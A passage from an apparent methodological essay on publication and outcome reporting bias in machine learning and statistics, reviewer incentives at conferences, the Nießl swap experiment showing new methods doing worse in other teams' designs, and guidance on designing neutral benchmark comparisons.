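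To test more directly for outcome reporting bias, McGreivy and Hakim used what they call a natural experiment, comparing the 76 papers in which the learned solver was faster with 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks. These networks are trained until their output satisfies the equation, which usually takes hours or days, whereas a standard solver takes between a fraction of a second and a few minutes. The researchers who trained the networks almost certainly knew this, because they had run a standard solver themselves to check accuracy, and most of them were trying to make such networks faster. Both groups of papers report accuracy relative to standard solvers, so without outcome reporting bias both should report speed about equally often. The speed comparison appeared in the abstracts of 61 of the 76 papers with faster solvers (80%), but in only 5 of the 60 abstracts on physics-informed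 networks (8%). Only 7 of those 60 papers (12%) mentioned it anywhere.

This contrast overstates the bias, because McGreivy and Hakim included in the first group only papers that compared a network's speed with a standard solver's. This excluded any paper whose network was faster but which never mentioned speed. The second group had no such condition. Of the seven papers in the second group that reported speed, five (71%) put it in the abstract, close to the 80% in the first group.

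More tellingly, 53 of the 60 papers omitted an easy speed comparison, even though speed is supposed to be an advantage of learned solvers. Some authors may have seen no need to say that the networks are slower because every specialist knew it, but a newcomer would not learn it from these papers. McGreivy and Hakim describe their results as evidence of reporting bias, not proof.

They also read individual papers closely and found selective reporting. Six papers gave running times for some of their equations but not for others. Some highlighted only the equation on which the method did best, and several measured performance in unusual ways that made a result look better or hid that the method had been outperformed. These cases show that authors select results, but not how often they do so in machine learning as a whole.

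### What conferences ask of reviewers

Researchers in machine learning publish mainly at conferences, where volunteer reviewers judge each submission. The current written rules of the largest conferences don't require a new method that beats the state of the art, meaning the best results published so far, though critics often say that reviewers insist on one. ICLR told its reviewers for 2026 that a lack of state-of-the-art results is not by itself a reason to reject a paper, and asked them to look for new, relevant and impactful knowledge. The ICML and NeurIPS guidelines for the same year state that originality doesn't require a new method and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable.

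Still, the guidelines leave reviewers plenty of room to favor novelty and improvement. ICML reviewers score originality and significance separately from soundness, and to earn a clear "accept", a paper should also have a high impact on at least one sub-area of AI or a moderate to high impact on more than one. One of the questions on significance at NeurIPS is whether a submission handles a difficult task "in a better way than previous work". Reviewers at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, rate novelty as one of three aspects, and under CoRL's *instruction for reviews* for 2026, reviewers judge papers on robot learning by the significance and novelty of their results. A careful comparison without a clear winner can meet all these criteria, but its authors have to explain why it matters, while authors whose method wins can point to a table of results.

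NeurIPS also lets authors submit a paper as a "negative result", but the result must be surprising, matter to many people and come with a deeper analysis of what went wrong. The eight unsuccessful teams in the story would probably not have qualified at first, since few people are surprised when an untested idea fails. Once the other two teams had published their successes, the same failures would contradict a common belief and so become publishable. But by then most of the eight would have moved on to other work.

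ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for conferences on language processing, keeps a list of common but doubtful reasons for criticising a paper. The list includes objections that results are not surprising, are negative, fail to surpass the state of the art or are not novel. Reviewers who think they have seen a method before must give a reference, and authors can report reviews that break these rules. The organisers compiled the list from problems at past conferences, so at least some reviewers do raise such objections.

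How reviewers apply the written rules is harder to establish. ICLR's guide includes, as a model for others, a review that recommends rejecting a paper on reinforcement learning. Among many other complaints, the reviewer notes that the new method hardly improves on the standard method in one task and does worse than a competitor in another. But the reviewer also suspects that the competitor lost elsewhere only because the authors hadn't tuned it, and objects that they gave all methods the same step size, which may suit only the new one. So a reviewer who expects an improvement can also be strict about how the authors obtained it.

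#### Effects on acceptance

*AppliedScientist* (2026), which describes a system that revises papers in response to AI-written reviews, used a language model to sort reviewers' criticisms of 500 randomly sampled ICLR rejections. In 48% of the rejections, the criticism concerned only execution, such as missing baselines, weak evidence or unclear writing. In 35% it concerned only the idea, such as its novelty or significance, and in 17% it concerned both. Reviewers therefore criticized the idea in about half of the rejected papers.

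When revising papers, the system could often satisfy its AI reviewer by adding experiments or baselines, but it rarely changed the reviewer's assessment of novelty. If human reviewers behave similarly, authors whose paper lacks novelty have little to gain from a better comparison. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) also includes criteria drawn from a set of reviews. The criteria list a perceived lack of novelty among the most common reasons for rejection. They also cover whether a paper clearly improves on state-of-the-art baselines and whether those baselines are weak or poorly tuned.

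None of this measures how much failing to improve on existing methods lowers a paper's chances of acceptance. Reviewers also complain about the novelty of accepted papers, and there was no group of accepted papers to compare with the 500 rejected ones. Papers without an improvement may also be worse in other ways. A direct test would be to send reviewers two versions of the same paper, identical except that the new method outperforms existing ones in one version and only matches them in the other.

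The psychologist Jeff Bowers describes the reviews of his ICML submission on when image-generating models succeed or fail at combining familiar features in new ways. A critical reviewer complained that the paper offered no method. The editor also remarked that it proposed no method to overcome the failures, but added that this wasn't necessary for acceptance and that an empirical paper needed a more thorough investigation. This is one disappointed author's account, and the editor's request for more may have been justified.

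### How much incentives explain

Karl and colleagues think that reviewers follow their guidelines, but that performance has become a stand-in for a paper's worth because significance is hard to judge and anyone can see which number in a table is highest. Researchers who could re-implement and test existing methods therefore propose new ones, which have a better chance of publication. This is plausible, but Karl and colleagues argue for it without measuring the effect. They also acknowledge that reviewers had rejected some of their own papers for lacking competitive results.

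Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) criticize experimental practice in machine learning in *Position*, which appeared at the same conference. They attribute its problems to publication bias, pressure to publish and a lack of awareness among researchers, and don't suspect deliberate wrongdoing. They think the chance of publication encourages authors to keep searching for a setup in which the new method performs best. They quote a 2018 paper by Sculley and colleagues, who complained that empirical studies had become "challenges to be 'won'" when they should help researchers understand how methods behave. Herrmann and colleagues present good evidence that many reported gains failed to hold up in later studies, but their argument linking those failures to incentives rests partly on analogy with other sciences.

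McGreivy and Hakim add a motive specific to their field, though they have no data on careers to test it. People who apply machine learning to physics have careers that depend on its usefulness there, so a negative result can undermine the case for their own research area.

They also expect papers with weak baselines or selective reporting to attract more citations, other things being equal. The citation counts in their review don't clearly support this. Nine of the ten most-cited papers used a weak baseline, but so did 79% of all the papers. The median number of citations was 18.5 for the 60 papers with weak baselines and 25.5 for the 14 with fair ones. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, and the groups differ in subject, so these medians don't show that fair baselines attract more citations either. Boulesteix and colleagues (2013) believe that good comparison studies are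 usually widely read and cited, so journals risk little by publishing them.

Failures could also go unpublished without any pressure from reviewers. Boulesteix, Stierle and Hapfelmeier remark that medical statisticians often see a partner lose enthusiasm for a project after a few insignificant results, and a developer whose method doesn't work may prefer to try the next idea. Competition can also discourage researchers from publishing failures. Karl and colleagues cite a 2021 economic model by Bobtcheff and colleagues, in which publishing failures benefits both researchers and society as long as the race is not winner-takes-all. When only the first team to succeed is rewarded, a team may do better by letting its rivals repeat its mistakes. If such motives matter as much as the fear of rejection, more tolerant reviewers would get only some of the missing failures published.

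### The case for demanding an improvement

Requiring a new method to beat the old ones is an easy way to screen ideas. In the example with 1,000 ideas and a false-success rate of 5%, the filter keeps out 855 of the 900 that are no better than existing methods and loses only 20 of the 100 good ones. Publishing every result would produce 1,000 papers instead of 125, all of which someone would have to review. Readers would learn little from most of the additional papers, because a failure only lowers the chance that an idea is really better from 10% to about 2%, while a success raises it to 64%.

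Boulesteix and colleagues (2013), who want to see more negative findings in print, accept much of this. They write that most researchers probably have more ideas that disappoint than ideas that work, and that publishing all the failures would be impossible and uninteresting. Editors would have to judge subjectively which failed ideas had been promising enough to interest readers. The 2015 definition of publication bias allows such decisions, since rejecting a senseless idea or a badly designed experiment doesn't count as bias.

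Karl and colleagues agree that papers with an improvement probably have more impact on average than papers without one. They also discuss the objection that a failure is weak evidence about an idea, because the authors may have chosen poor settings or made a programming error. They answer that a success can come from a lucky setting or a favourable choice of data, and that reviewers need to check for both. One could add that a failure that persists after several attempts to fix it may be better tested than a success, because authors check disappointing results more closely than pleasing ones.

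The value of a published failure also depends on how many people it would help. In 1994 Bengio and colleagues showed why recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, have trouble learning connections across long sequences. The problem affected everyone who used such networks, and in 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced a design, long short-term memory, that addressed it. Karl and colleagues think failures of established methods, such as recurrent networks, already get published more easily than failures of new ideas. Favoring established methods seems reasonable when a new idea is so odd that nobody else would try it. But if ten teams are likely to have the same idea, the first to publish its failure could save the other nine the work.

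The screening also depends on reliable experiments. At a false-success rate of 20%, 180 useless ideas pass instead of 45. Demanding a larger improvement would stop some of them, but it would also give authors more reason to search for a data set, metric or setting that produces one.

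## Why a method does worse in another group's experiment

Buchka and colleagues found that new methods won about 95% of the comparisons in the papers that introduced them and 64% in later papers. Biased choices and selective publication can both cause such a drop. But a method can also do worse because the later team is less skilled at using it or tests it on data it was never meant for. In either case, the inventors' claim may have been fair for the users and data they had in mind.

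In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) looked for these causes in real methods by swapping the study designs of published papers. They took two papers introducing methods A and B for the same task and reran both comparisons to check the results. Then they tested A with the data sets, competing methods and evaluation criteria from B's paper, and B with those from A's. Because they borrowed both designs, they could not shape them to suit their own expectations. They also fixed each method's settings before seeing any results.

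Nießl and colleagues needed papers whose code was public and still ran. Most candidates did not qualify, often because the code for the method had been released but the code for the comparison had not, so they stopped at two papers for each of two tasks. The reruns did not match every published number, but they supported the conclusion of all four papers that the new method performs well in its own paper's experimental design. False or irreproducible results therefore cannot explain what happened after the swap.

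### Four methods in each other's designs

The methods in the first pair, PINSPlus and NEMO (both from 2019), divide patients with one type of cancer into subtypes, using three kinds of molecular data. Nobody knows the true subtypes, so researchers check whether the resulting groups differ in something the method didn't use, such as how long the patients survived. The PINSPlus paper compared the method with three competitors on 34 data sets and used survival as the only criterion. The NEMO paper used ten data sets and nine competitors, of which Nießl and colleagues could run seven. Two of its four criteria were based on survival and two on clinical variables such as whether the cancer had spread.

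SFMEB and MBCdeg, both from 2021, are methods for finding genes that are more active in one group of samples than in another. Their inventors tested them mainly on simulated data, where the right answer is known, and scored them by AUC, which here measures how well a method ranks genes that differ between the groups above genes that don't. Nießl and colleagues decided in advance to concentrate on MBCdeg2, the second of MBCdeg's two versions.

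| Method | In its own design | In the other paper's design |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Significant survival differences in 25 of 34 data sets (best competitor: 12) | Fourth and sixth of eight methods on two criteria, among the worst three on another |
| NEMO | Significant survival differences in 6 of 10 data sets (best competitor: 5) | Significant survival differences in 16 of 34 data sets (best competitor: 12) |
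| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 settings | Last in 17 of 24 settings |
| MBCdeg2 | Good when up to 45% of the genes differ, with some failures from 55% | Last in 10 of 15 settings, second in 4 |

Three of the four methods did clearly worse in the other paper's design. NEMO stayed ahead, although its lead in its own paper was smaller than PINSPlus's lead in its own. PINSPlus still found more survival differences than NEMO on the 34 data sets from the PINSPlus paper, while NEMO found more on the ten from the NEMO paper. Readers of either paper would have had good reason to prefer its method.

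SFMEB's median AUC was about 0.65 in all 24 of the new settings, while its competitors' scores varied widely, so its rank depended on how well they did. In five settings, where many genes differed and most of them in the same direction, the competitors did so badly that SFMEB clearly won. But SFMEB also scored lower than in its own paper, where its median AUC was never below 0.72.

The rerun also uncovered a mistake that had hurt the inventors' own method, SFMEB. The software they used to calculate the AUC sometimes reversed the scale, turning a poor score of 0.3 into a good one of 0.7. This had happened only to competing methods, so after the correction SFMEB's lead in their own experimental design was larger than they had claimed. Researchers may be more likely to miss errors that favour their own method, but they also miss some that hurt it.

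### Why the data mattered most

Nießl and colleagues also swapped parts of the study design separately. For the cancer methods, they combined two versions each of the data sets, competing methods and criteria into eight designs. PINSPlus ranked first on survival in every design that used its own paper's data sets, and was among the worst in every design that used NEMO's. Changing the competing methods or the criteria made much less difference. For example, the NEMO paper's stricter calculation of statistical significance did not affect PINSPlus's ranks.

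NEMO ranked first or second on every criterion in six of the eight designs. It did considerably worse on two criteria in the design that combined the PINSPlus data sets with NEMO's own competitors and criteria. The ranks of SFMEB and MBCdeg2 also depended mainly on the simulated data. The choice of competitors mattered little, partly because the two papers shared some of them.

The result for PINSPlus is surprising because both papers took their data from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, and used the same three kinds of measurement. The PINSPlus paper covered 34 cancer types, including all ten of NEMO's, and PINSPlus had found significant survival differences in nine of those ten. Nießl and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to preprocessing, the steps that turn the raw data into the table given to a method.

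For each cancer type, the NEMO paper kept only the 5,000 methylation measurements that varied most between patients. The PINSPlus paper made no such selection and kept more than 360,000 in five of the ten data sets. The papers also handled missing values differently. The number of patients differed substantially between the papers in two data sets (110 against 341 for one type of lung cancer) but by at most nine in the other eight, so differences in the patients included are unlikely to explain most of the reversal.

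Preprocessing may not be the whole explanation, because the two teams probably downloaded different versions of the data. Counting significant results also exaggerates small changes. Three of PINSPlus's nine successes had *p*-values between 0.03 and 0.05, so a slight shift could have turned them into failures. But PINSPlus ranked only sixth on the average strength of the survival differences, a measure that doesn't depend on a cut-off.

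Results from simulated data can be just as sensitive. Bartoš and colleagues cite several studies in which small changes to how researchers generated the data markedly changed the results. The simulations in the second pair had much larger differences. MBCdeg's simulations always had three samples per group, while SFMEB's had between one and eight. SFMEB's simulations also included genes completely inactive in one group, and some mixed two kinds of data.

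### Designs fitted to methods, and methods fitted to designs

One explanation for the drop is that the inventors fitted the study design to their method, or their method to the design. Nießl and colleagues don't assume that any of the four teams did this, but they cannot rule it out. Other researchers have done it on purpose to demonstrate the effect.

NEMO provides a small piece of evidence that experimental designs fitted to the new method cause much of the usual drop. Its inventors had published a large comparison of existing methods in 2018, and a year later they added NEMO's results to it. They could not have picked the data sets, competitors or criteria after seeing how NEMO performed, and NEMO is the one method that kept its lead. But this is a single case, and the inventors could still have fitted NEMO to the ten data sets, which they knew well.

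MBCdeg2 did badly in SFMEB's design, but fitting to its inventors' own simulations seems a less likely reason. The core of MBCdeg is a clustering algorithm that other researchers had published for a different purpose, so the inventors could not have fitted that part to their simulations, though they could have fitted others, such as the number of clusters. Their simulations even seemed to favour a competitor, TCC, an earlier method from the same group, because they generated the data with TCC's software and TCC's way of making samples comparable was designed for such data.

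### Losing the expert

Inventors usually know their own method better than they know the competing methods. In the swapped designs, Nießl and colleagues ran every method as ordinary users, so the new method lost the benefit of its inventors' expertise, while the competitors were run with much the same expertise as before. Some of the new method's lead could disappear for this reason even if the inventors had made every choice fairly.

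Nießl and colleagues kept the default settings of PINSPlus and NEMO because both papers had used them on similar data. They suspect PINSPlus's inventors might have prepared the NEMO data differently, for instance by rescaling each measurement to the same mean and spread. For SFMEB, Nießl and colleagues used the settings from the original simulation most similar to the new ones. An expert might have chosen better settings, but the experiment cannot show how much better.

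Users of MBCdeg2 must choose the number of clusters, and its inventors had mostly used three: genes more active in the first group, genes more active in the second, and genes that don't differ. Their paper suggests that other numbers might suit some of SFMEB's simulations, so Nießl and colleagues also tried two and five clusters where appropriate, but neither improved the results. The number of clusters is therefore a less likely cause of MBCdeg2's worse performance, though the MBCdeg2 paper has no advice on genes that are completely inactive in one group.

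A competing method's results can also depend on the user's skill. Two of PINSPlus's competitors require the user to read the best number of clusters off a set of plots, and Nießl and colleagues could not always tell which number to choose. SNF, the only competing method in both the PINSPlus and NEMO papers, gave considerably different results with the two papers' settings, though neither paper's settings were consistently better.

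### Using a method outside its field

A method may also do worse because the new test doesn't use its main strength. NEMO can handle patients who lack one kind of molecular measurement, and its lead in its own paper was larger on data that included such patients. The swapped designs contained none, because PINSPlus cannot process them. SFMEB works without normalisation, the step that makes gene counts comparable between samples. Normalisation easily goes wrong in several of its inventors' simulations, but not in those that Nießl and colleagues took from the MBCdeg paper.

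It can be hard to tell whether a test falls outside a method's intended use. PINSPlus's inventors had judged it only by survival, so worse results than its rivals' on other clinical variables may be weak evidence of how well it does its intended job. But they had presented it as a method for finding cancer subtypes, and doctors might reasonably expect subtypes to differ in more than survival. Nießl and colleagues kept the other variables in their comparison.

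MBCdeg's later history is the best evidence that the field matters. Its inventors had already reported in 2021 that it sometimes fails when more than half of the genes differ, because it misidentifies the cluster of unchanged genes. In SFMEB's design, MBCdeg2's scores fell sharply in four settings, all with at least 60% of the genes differing, so these failures were predictable from the known weakness. That weakness doesn't obviously explain the other six or more of the ten defeats, although a milder form of the same problem may have contributed.

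Makino, Shimizu and Kadota (2023) responded to this weakness in *Enhanced clustering-based differential expression analysis method for RNA-seq data* with a third version that differs only in its normalisation. They note that more and more studies, including the swap experiment, use simulations in which over half of the genes differ, and that such data also occur in practice. The new version did better in many settings but introduced a new weakness. When 45% of the genes differed, nine-tenths of them in the same direction, its AUC was about 0.91 in 13 runs but only about 0.64 in the other seven.

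A year later, Ichikawa and Kadota (2024) changed the normalisation again in *MBCdeg4*. They recommend the fourth version over all earlier ones, but advise using MBCdeg2 when fewer than half of the genes are known to differ. They say the fourth version gives the clustering algorithm the wrong kind of correction factor, and that this mistake happens to help when most genes differ. The best version depends on the data, as the field explanation implies, but users may not know how many genes differ, since that is part of what they want to find out. Both papers tested the new versions only in the group's own simulation framework, so they don't show how these versions would do in SFMEB's design.

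A method's inventors can explain away almost any poor result by saying that the method wasn't meant for that kind of data. This explanation is more convincing if they stated the limitation before the poor result, as MBCdeg's inventors did.

### What would separate the explanations

According to Sauer, who led the experiment under the name Nießl, a proper test for optimistic bias would require several neutral teams to repeat the original study, keeping its research question but making all the other choices afresh. Each team would need the same expertise in every method as the original authors. If the original result were systematically more favourable than the repetitions, the difference would be bias.

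Sauer thinks this is hardly feasible. Papers rarely state their research question precisely enough to show, for example, how much another group can change a simulation or a hyperparameter before it is testing a different claim. It is also hard to find people who know a method as well as its inventors but have no stake in it.

Smaller tests could still separate some of the causes. Suppose the classification tree beats nearest neighbours by 4 points in the paper that introduced it but by only 1 point in another team's study. The tree's inventors could choose its settings for the other team's data without seeing the test results. If the lead rose to 2 points, expertise would account for 1 point of the drop. The other team could then collect new data sets of the kind the inventors had recommended the tree for. If the lead rose to 3 points on these data sets, again with the inventors choosing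 the settings, the field of application would account for another point. The remaining point would suggest bias or luck in the original study.

The share of the drop attributed to each cause might differ if the tests were done in the other order. Expert settings may help little on familiar kinds of data and a great deal on unfamiliar ones, so part of the drop may come from the combination of unfamiliar data and the lack of expert settings. If so, there is no single correct way to divide the drop between the two causes.

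PINSPlus did well on data that its inventors had prepared and badly on data that NEMO's inventors had prepared, and this could have several explanations. If PINSPlus's inventors would have known how to adapt it to the second kind of data, the cause was a lack of expertise in using it. If they intended it only for the first kind, the cause was that it was used on data it wasn't meant for. If they had tried several ways of preparing the data and kept the one with the best results, the cause was bias. These results alone don't show which explanation is right, but a record of what PINSPlus's inventors tried, or a test with settings they chose, might.

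### When the later study is the unfair one

When a method does worse in a later study, the later result may also be biased. If the later team is introducing its own method, the older method is now a competitor and faces the usual disadvantages. Even Nießl and colleagues, who had no stake in any of the four methods, tested each one in a design that another team had built to introduce a different method, which may have put the tested method at a disadvantage.

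However, a later study can still be fair if a method does worse because the researchers have little experience with it. Nießl and colleagues think it may be even more important to know how a method performs for non-experts than for experts, since its inventors can't supervise every application. By that standard, doing worse when non-experts use it is a weakness of the method.

### What four methods can and cannot show

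Three of the four methods did worse, which is very weak evidence about methods in general. Even if the four were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of methods that do worse in another team's design would run from 19% to 99%. They were not a random sample, because Nießl and colleagues found them through an informal search and needed working public code. Authors who share such code may also be more careful than most. Each method was tested in only one new design, and a different one might have given a different result.

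Testing more methods would help with some of these problems. Suppose the score of method *i* in the design from method *j*'s paper is the sum of the method's general quality *mᵢ*, the easiness of the design *dⱼ*, and a home advantage *h* that applies only when *i* = *j*. For two methods A and B, quality and easiness then cancel out:

*h* = (score of A at home + score of B at home − score of A away − score of B away) / 2.

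With ten methods and ten designs, researchers could estimate the average home advantage much more precisely and see how much a method's score varies among designs that other people chose. But *h* would still combine the effects of fitted designs, fitted methods, the inventors' expertise and the choice of a suitable field, because a swap changes all of them at once. To measure how much each contributes, researchers would have to separately vary who runs each method and which data it receives.

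## Designing and judging an independent comparison

A team with no stake in any method still has to choose data sets, settings and criteria, and these choices can change the ranking. Most advice on independent comparisons is therefore to make these choices before seeing the results, for reasons that don't depend on which method wins. Weber and colleagues give ten guidelines for computational biology. In *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018), Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues give similar advice for clustering, where comparisons are harder because the right answer is usually unknown.

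### The question and the methods

The team could ask whether the error rates of the two classifiers differ by at least 2 percentage points on average, on tables of laboratory measurements from 100 to 1,000 patients. This question specifies the criterion, the kind of data and the smallest difference that would matter to a user, whereas "Which classifier is better?" is too vague to test. Weber and colleagues warn that a very broad question can create more work than a team can handle, and that the answer to a very narrow one may mislead readers who apply it elsewhere.

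If the team wants to advise doctors on tumour classifiers in general, it also has to decide which methods to include. Weber and colleagues think a neutral comparison should ideally cover every available method. Where this is impractical, they suggest rules such as including only methods whose software is free, runs on common operating systems, and installs with reasonable troubleshooting. Such rules favour methods with well-maintained software, but users would struggle to run the others anyway. The team should justify leaving out any widely used method. Van Mechelen and colleagues add that the team should include the winners of earlier studies, and look for them outside its own discipline.

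Boulesteix and colleagues (2017) also suggest a counterpart to the placebo, a method that by design does no better than chance. If 5% of the tumours are malignant, a program that always predicts "benign" has an error rate of 5%. By this criterion, a classifier with an error rate of 6% is worse than using no classifier, even if it beats all its competitors.

### Which data sets, and how many

Boulesteix and colleagues accept three reasons for excluding a data set: its quality is poor, the methods are hard to score on it (perhaps because it has few patients), or the team wants a more uniform collection that is easier to interpret. The team can apply a rule such as "at least 100 patients and at most 10% missing values" without running either classifier. Boulesteix and colleagues also recommend a flowchart, like those in reports of clinical trials, that shows how many data sets the team found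 and why it excluded any of them.

Data sets can also be too easy or too hard to show differences between the methods. Weber and colleagues mention FlowCAP-II, a challenge on cell measurements in which several algorithms were perfect on two data sets and none did well on a third. A trial run with a simple baseline can reveal some of the data sets that are too easy.

Researchers can generate as much simulated data as they like, with known right answers, but methods may rank differently on real data. Van Mechelen and colleagues describe a 2006 study of clustering algorithms by Schepers and colleagues in which this happened. The real data violated assumptions built into the simulation, and a new simulation without those assumptions confirmed that they had caused the discrepancy.

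The number of data sets follows from a short calculation. Let *d* be the true average difference between two methods and *s* its standard deviation across data sets. The mean difference over *n* data sets then has a standard error of *s*/√*n*. At the usual 5% level, the team will call the difference significant if the observed mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In 80% of studies, the observed mean will be no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the team therefore needs a true difference of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, which gives

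*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s*/*d*)².

With a standard deviation of 5 points and a difference of 2 points, this is 7.84 × 6.25 = 49 data sets. Other values give:

| Standard deviation across data sets | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 71 | 18 | 8 |
| 5 points | 196 | 49 | 22 |
| 7 points | 384 | 96 | 43 |

In the 2013 survey by Boulesteix and colleagues, the median comparison used five data sets and the largest used 21. The chance of a significant result is only about one in seven with five data sets if the standard deviation is 5 points and the true difference is 2 points. The observed difference would have to exceed 4.4 points to be significant, so any significant result in favour of the better method would overstate its advantage at least twofold, even if the team were completely neutral.

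The formula slightly underestimates the number of data sets needed, because the team has to estimate the standard deviation from the same data. The usual *t*-test needs two or three more than 49. Comparing more methods also raises the number. Ten methods form 45 pairs, and a simple correction for 45 tests raises it from 49 to about 105.

The calculation also assumes that the data sets are a random sample from some population, which is never quite true. Van Mechelen and colleagues still consider it a useful guide to the order of magnitude. More patients per data set would make each error rate more precise but wouldn't make up for having too few data sets, because much of the variation comes from real differences between data sets.

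### Settings, crashes and criteria

According to Weber and colleagues, a team can choose hyperparameters by using the default settings, relying on experience and published values, or searching systematically. Defaults show what an untrained user would get, and they save computing time. Weber and colleagues used them in one of their own comparisons, partly because the runs already took about a week on 192 processor cores. Whichever way the team chooses, it should treat all the methods alike. Van Mechelen and colleagues extend this to the time spent on programming and fixing bugs, which is harder to equalise because some programs have more bugs than others.

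The team also needs a rule for runs that fail. Boulesteix and colleagues distinguish results that are missing by design, because a method can't handle a certain kind of data, from those missing by accident, for instance when a program finds no solution. For accidental failures they recommend something like the intention-to-treat principle, by which trialists analyse all patients in their assigned groups, even those who stopped taking the drug. The data set stays in the comparison, and the failed method receives the score of the chance-level baseline or of the worst competitor. Leaving out failed runs would favour methods that crash on hard data sets, though the penalty can look harsh when a specialist could have fixed the problem in five minutes.

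Boulesteix and colleagues again follow clinical trials and advise choosing one primary measure for judging the methods in advance. The team might choose the error rate and treat running time and the share of missed cancers as secondary. Weber and colleagues also suggest recording how easy a program is to install and how well it is documented, since a user may prefer an adequate method that works immediately to the best one.

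When two methods each have a criterion that suits them, the team can score both methods on both criteria. Van Mechelen and colleagues give the example of Anderlucci and Hennig, who did this in 2014 for two approaches to clustering. One is designed to make the members of each group similar, and the other to recover the groups of an assumed statistical model. The model-based approach did surprisingly well on the other approach's criterion in most situations, which is better evidence in its favour than a win on its own criterion.

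### Safeguards and their costs

Rules made in advance can't cover every decision, such as whether to look for a bug when nearest neighbours does unexpectedly badly on one data set. Even a fairly neutral researcher may look harder when the method doing badly is a familiar one. Boulesteix and colleagues suggest making this decision blind. A colleague labels the methods A and B and withholds any error message that would identify them, and the analysts learn the names only at the end of the study. Kreutz and colleagues used blinding in a 2020 comparison of methods for finding differences in methylation in plant DNA.

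Blinding takes an extra person, and it may fail if analysts recognise a method by its running time or the form of its output. It also conflicts with the need for expertise, because nobody can repair a program without knowing which one it is. The team could have blinded analysts decide which results to check and someone else check them.

Asking the methods' authors to review the settings makes up for the team's lack of expertise. Weber and colleagues recommend posting a draft before peer review and consulting the authors, which in their experience brings very useful feedback. But some authors care more than others. The inventor of a recent tree method may reply the same day with better settings, while nobody replies on behalf of nearest neighbours, which makes the comparison less fair than if nobody had given advice. Authors who have seen the results can also tune their methods to the test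 data. To limit both problems, the team could ask for all advice before the final runs, give everyone the same information and deadline, and report who didn't answer.

A mixed team that includes experts on each method has this knowledge from the start. However, its members may favor different methods rather than be neutral, and they can disagree about what counts as a fair setting. Boulesteix and colleagues suggest that researchers who aren't neutral could delegate some decisions, such as the choice of competing methods or criteria, to people who are.

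Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before the results exist, lets readers check whether the team kept to its rules. In *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) say the plan should cover the design, the analysis, backup plans for common problems such as crashes, and what the team already knows about the data sets. Prior knowledge matters because most benchmark data are public. Unlike a clinical trialist, who can't know how future patients will respond, a benchmarking team may have read a dozen papers that report how tree-based methods perform on the same data sets, or may have run the comparison before registering it.

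Planning every detail in advance is also hard. Some of Lange's co-authors had worked on the comparison of 13 survival methods that Nießl and colleagues later reanalysed in 288 ways. They had tried to settle the design in advance and be as neutral as possible, but still had to make some choices during the study. Lange and colleagues therefore accept justified amendments, as long as the team reports every deviation from the original plan.

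### Analysis and reporting

A mean error rate can hide how a method performs on most data sets. If the tree is one point better on 45 data sets and 15 points worse on the other four, its mean is slightly worse, although it is the better choice for most users. Van Mechelen and colleagues recommend showing the whole distribution of results and always checking whether the ranking changes between kinds of data. For large simulations, they also recommend reporting the size of each difference, because with thousands of runs even trivial differences become statistically significant.

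Weber and colleagues advise against naming a single winner when the leading methods are close. They suggest using rankings on several criteria to identify a group of good methods, then describing the strengths of each, such as speed. They also consider it useful to name methods that consistently do badly, so that readers can avoid them.

The team should publish its code, data, settings and software versions so that others can repeat the comparison and correct it. Method developers have used published code to find cases where a benchmark had run their methods badly. Publishing these materials also makes it easier to add new methods later, but such additions can bring back bias because the developers who ask for their methods to be included may not be representative.

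### Exploratory and confirmatory comparisons

Not every comparison needs all these precautions. Lange and colleagues apply to methods research the distinction other sciences make between exploratory and confirmatory work. Exploratory research looks for patterns and produces hypotheses, so researchers can change the design as they learn. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis stated beforehand, with a fixed design, enough data sets and preferably new data. The main error to avoid is missing a promising method in exploratory research and endorsing a useless one in confirmatory research. Lange and colleagues value both kinds but object when researchers present exploratory results as confirmatory.

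They classify as exploratory nearly all evaluations in papers that introduce a new method. One reason is that a new method has no published track record, so its inventors lack the information to plan a confirmatory test. Another is that they prefer their own method and know it best. They have also often used the same data sets while developing the method, or at least knew what earlier studies had found on them.

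The argument about missing information seems the weakest of these, because inventors usually have plenty of unpublished results from which to form a hypothesis. They could also avoid reusing data by registering a plan and collecting new data sets. But a plan can't remove their preference for their own method or their greater skill with it. Lange and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as a paper that introduces a new method but also contains a confirmatory result about two existing ones.

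Lange and colleagues examined 115 articles from two biostatistics journals, nearly all from 2023, that tested methods on simulated or real data. In 106 of them (92%), the authors evaluated a method they proposed in the same article. No article described any of its research as exploratory or confirmatory, and only one stated explicit hypotheses. Lange and colleagues didn't count that one as confirmatory, because its authors had proposed some of the methods themselves and had tested them in simplified simulations. Many authors wrote that results were "as expected", which suggests that they had hypotheses but hadn't stated them.

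The 92% partly reflects the choice of journals, since both say they look for new methods. The survey also can't show how many of the articles reached wrong conclusions. But it shows that these journals rarely publish tests planned in advance to settle a stated question about existing methods.

A neutral comparison can be exploratory rather than confirmatory. For example, an independent team is exploring if it runs ten classifiers on whatever data it can find, without a hypothesis. Lange and colleagues place exploratory and confirmatory research at opposite ends of a scale, with the survival comparison between them. They endorse advice from preclinical medicine to treat all research as exploratory unless its authors explicitly say otherwise.

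### Two careful studies with different rankings

Even when two teams tune every method, they can reach different conclusions. In their study of optimisers for language models, Wen and colleagues found that the matrix-based Muon was better than MARS, which modifies AdamW to reduce gradient noise. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) found the reverse in another large study, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, for which they trained about 2,900 models using 30,000 GPU hours. For models with 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and MARS performed best, both clearly ahead of Muon. Wen and colleagues hadn't tested AdEMAMix.

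| | Wen and colleagues | Semenov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 130 million to 1.2 billion | 124 to 720 million |
| Text per training step (tokens) | At least 0.4 million | 0.02 to 0.26 million for the smallest models, 1 million for the largest |
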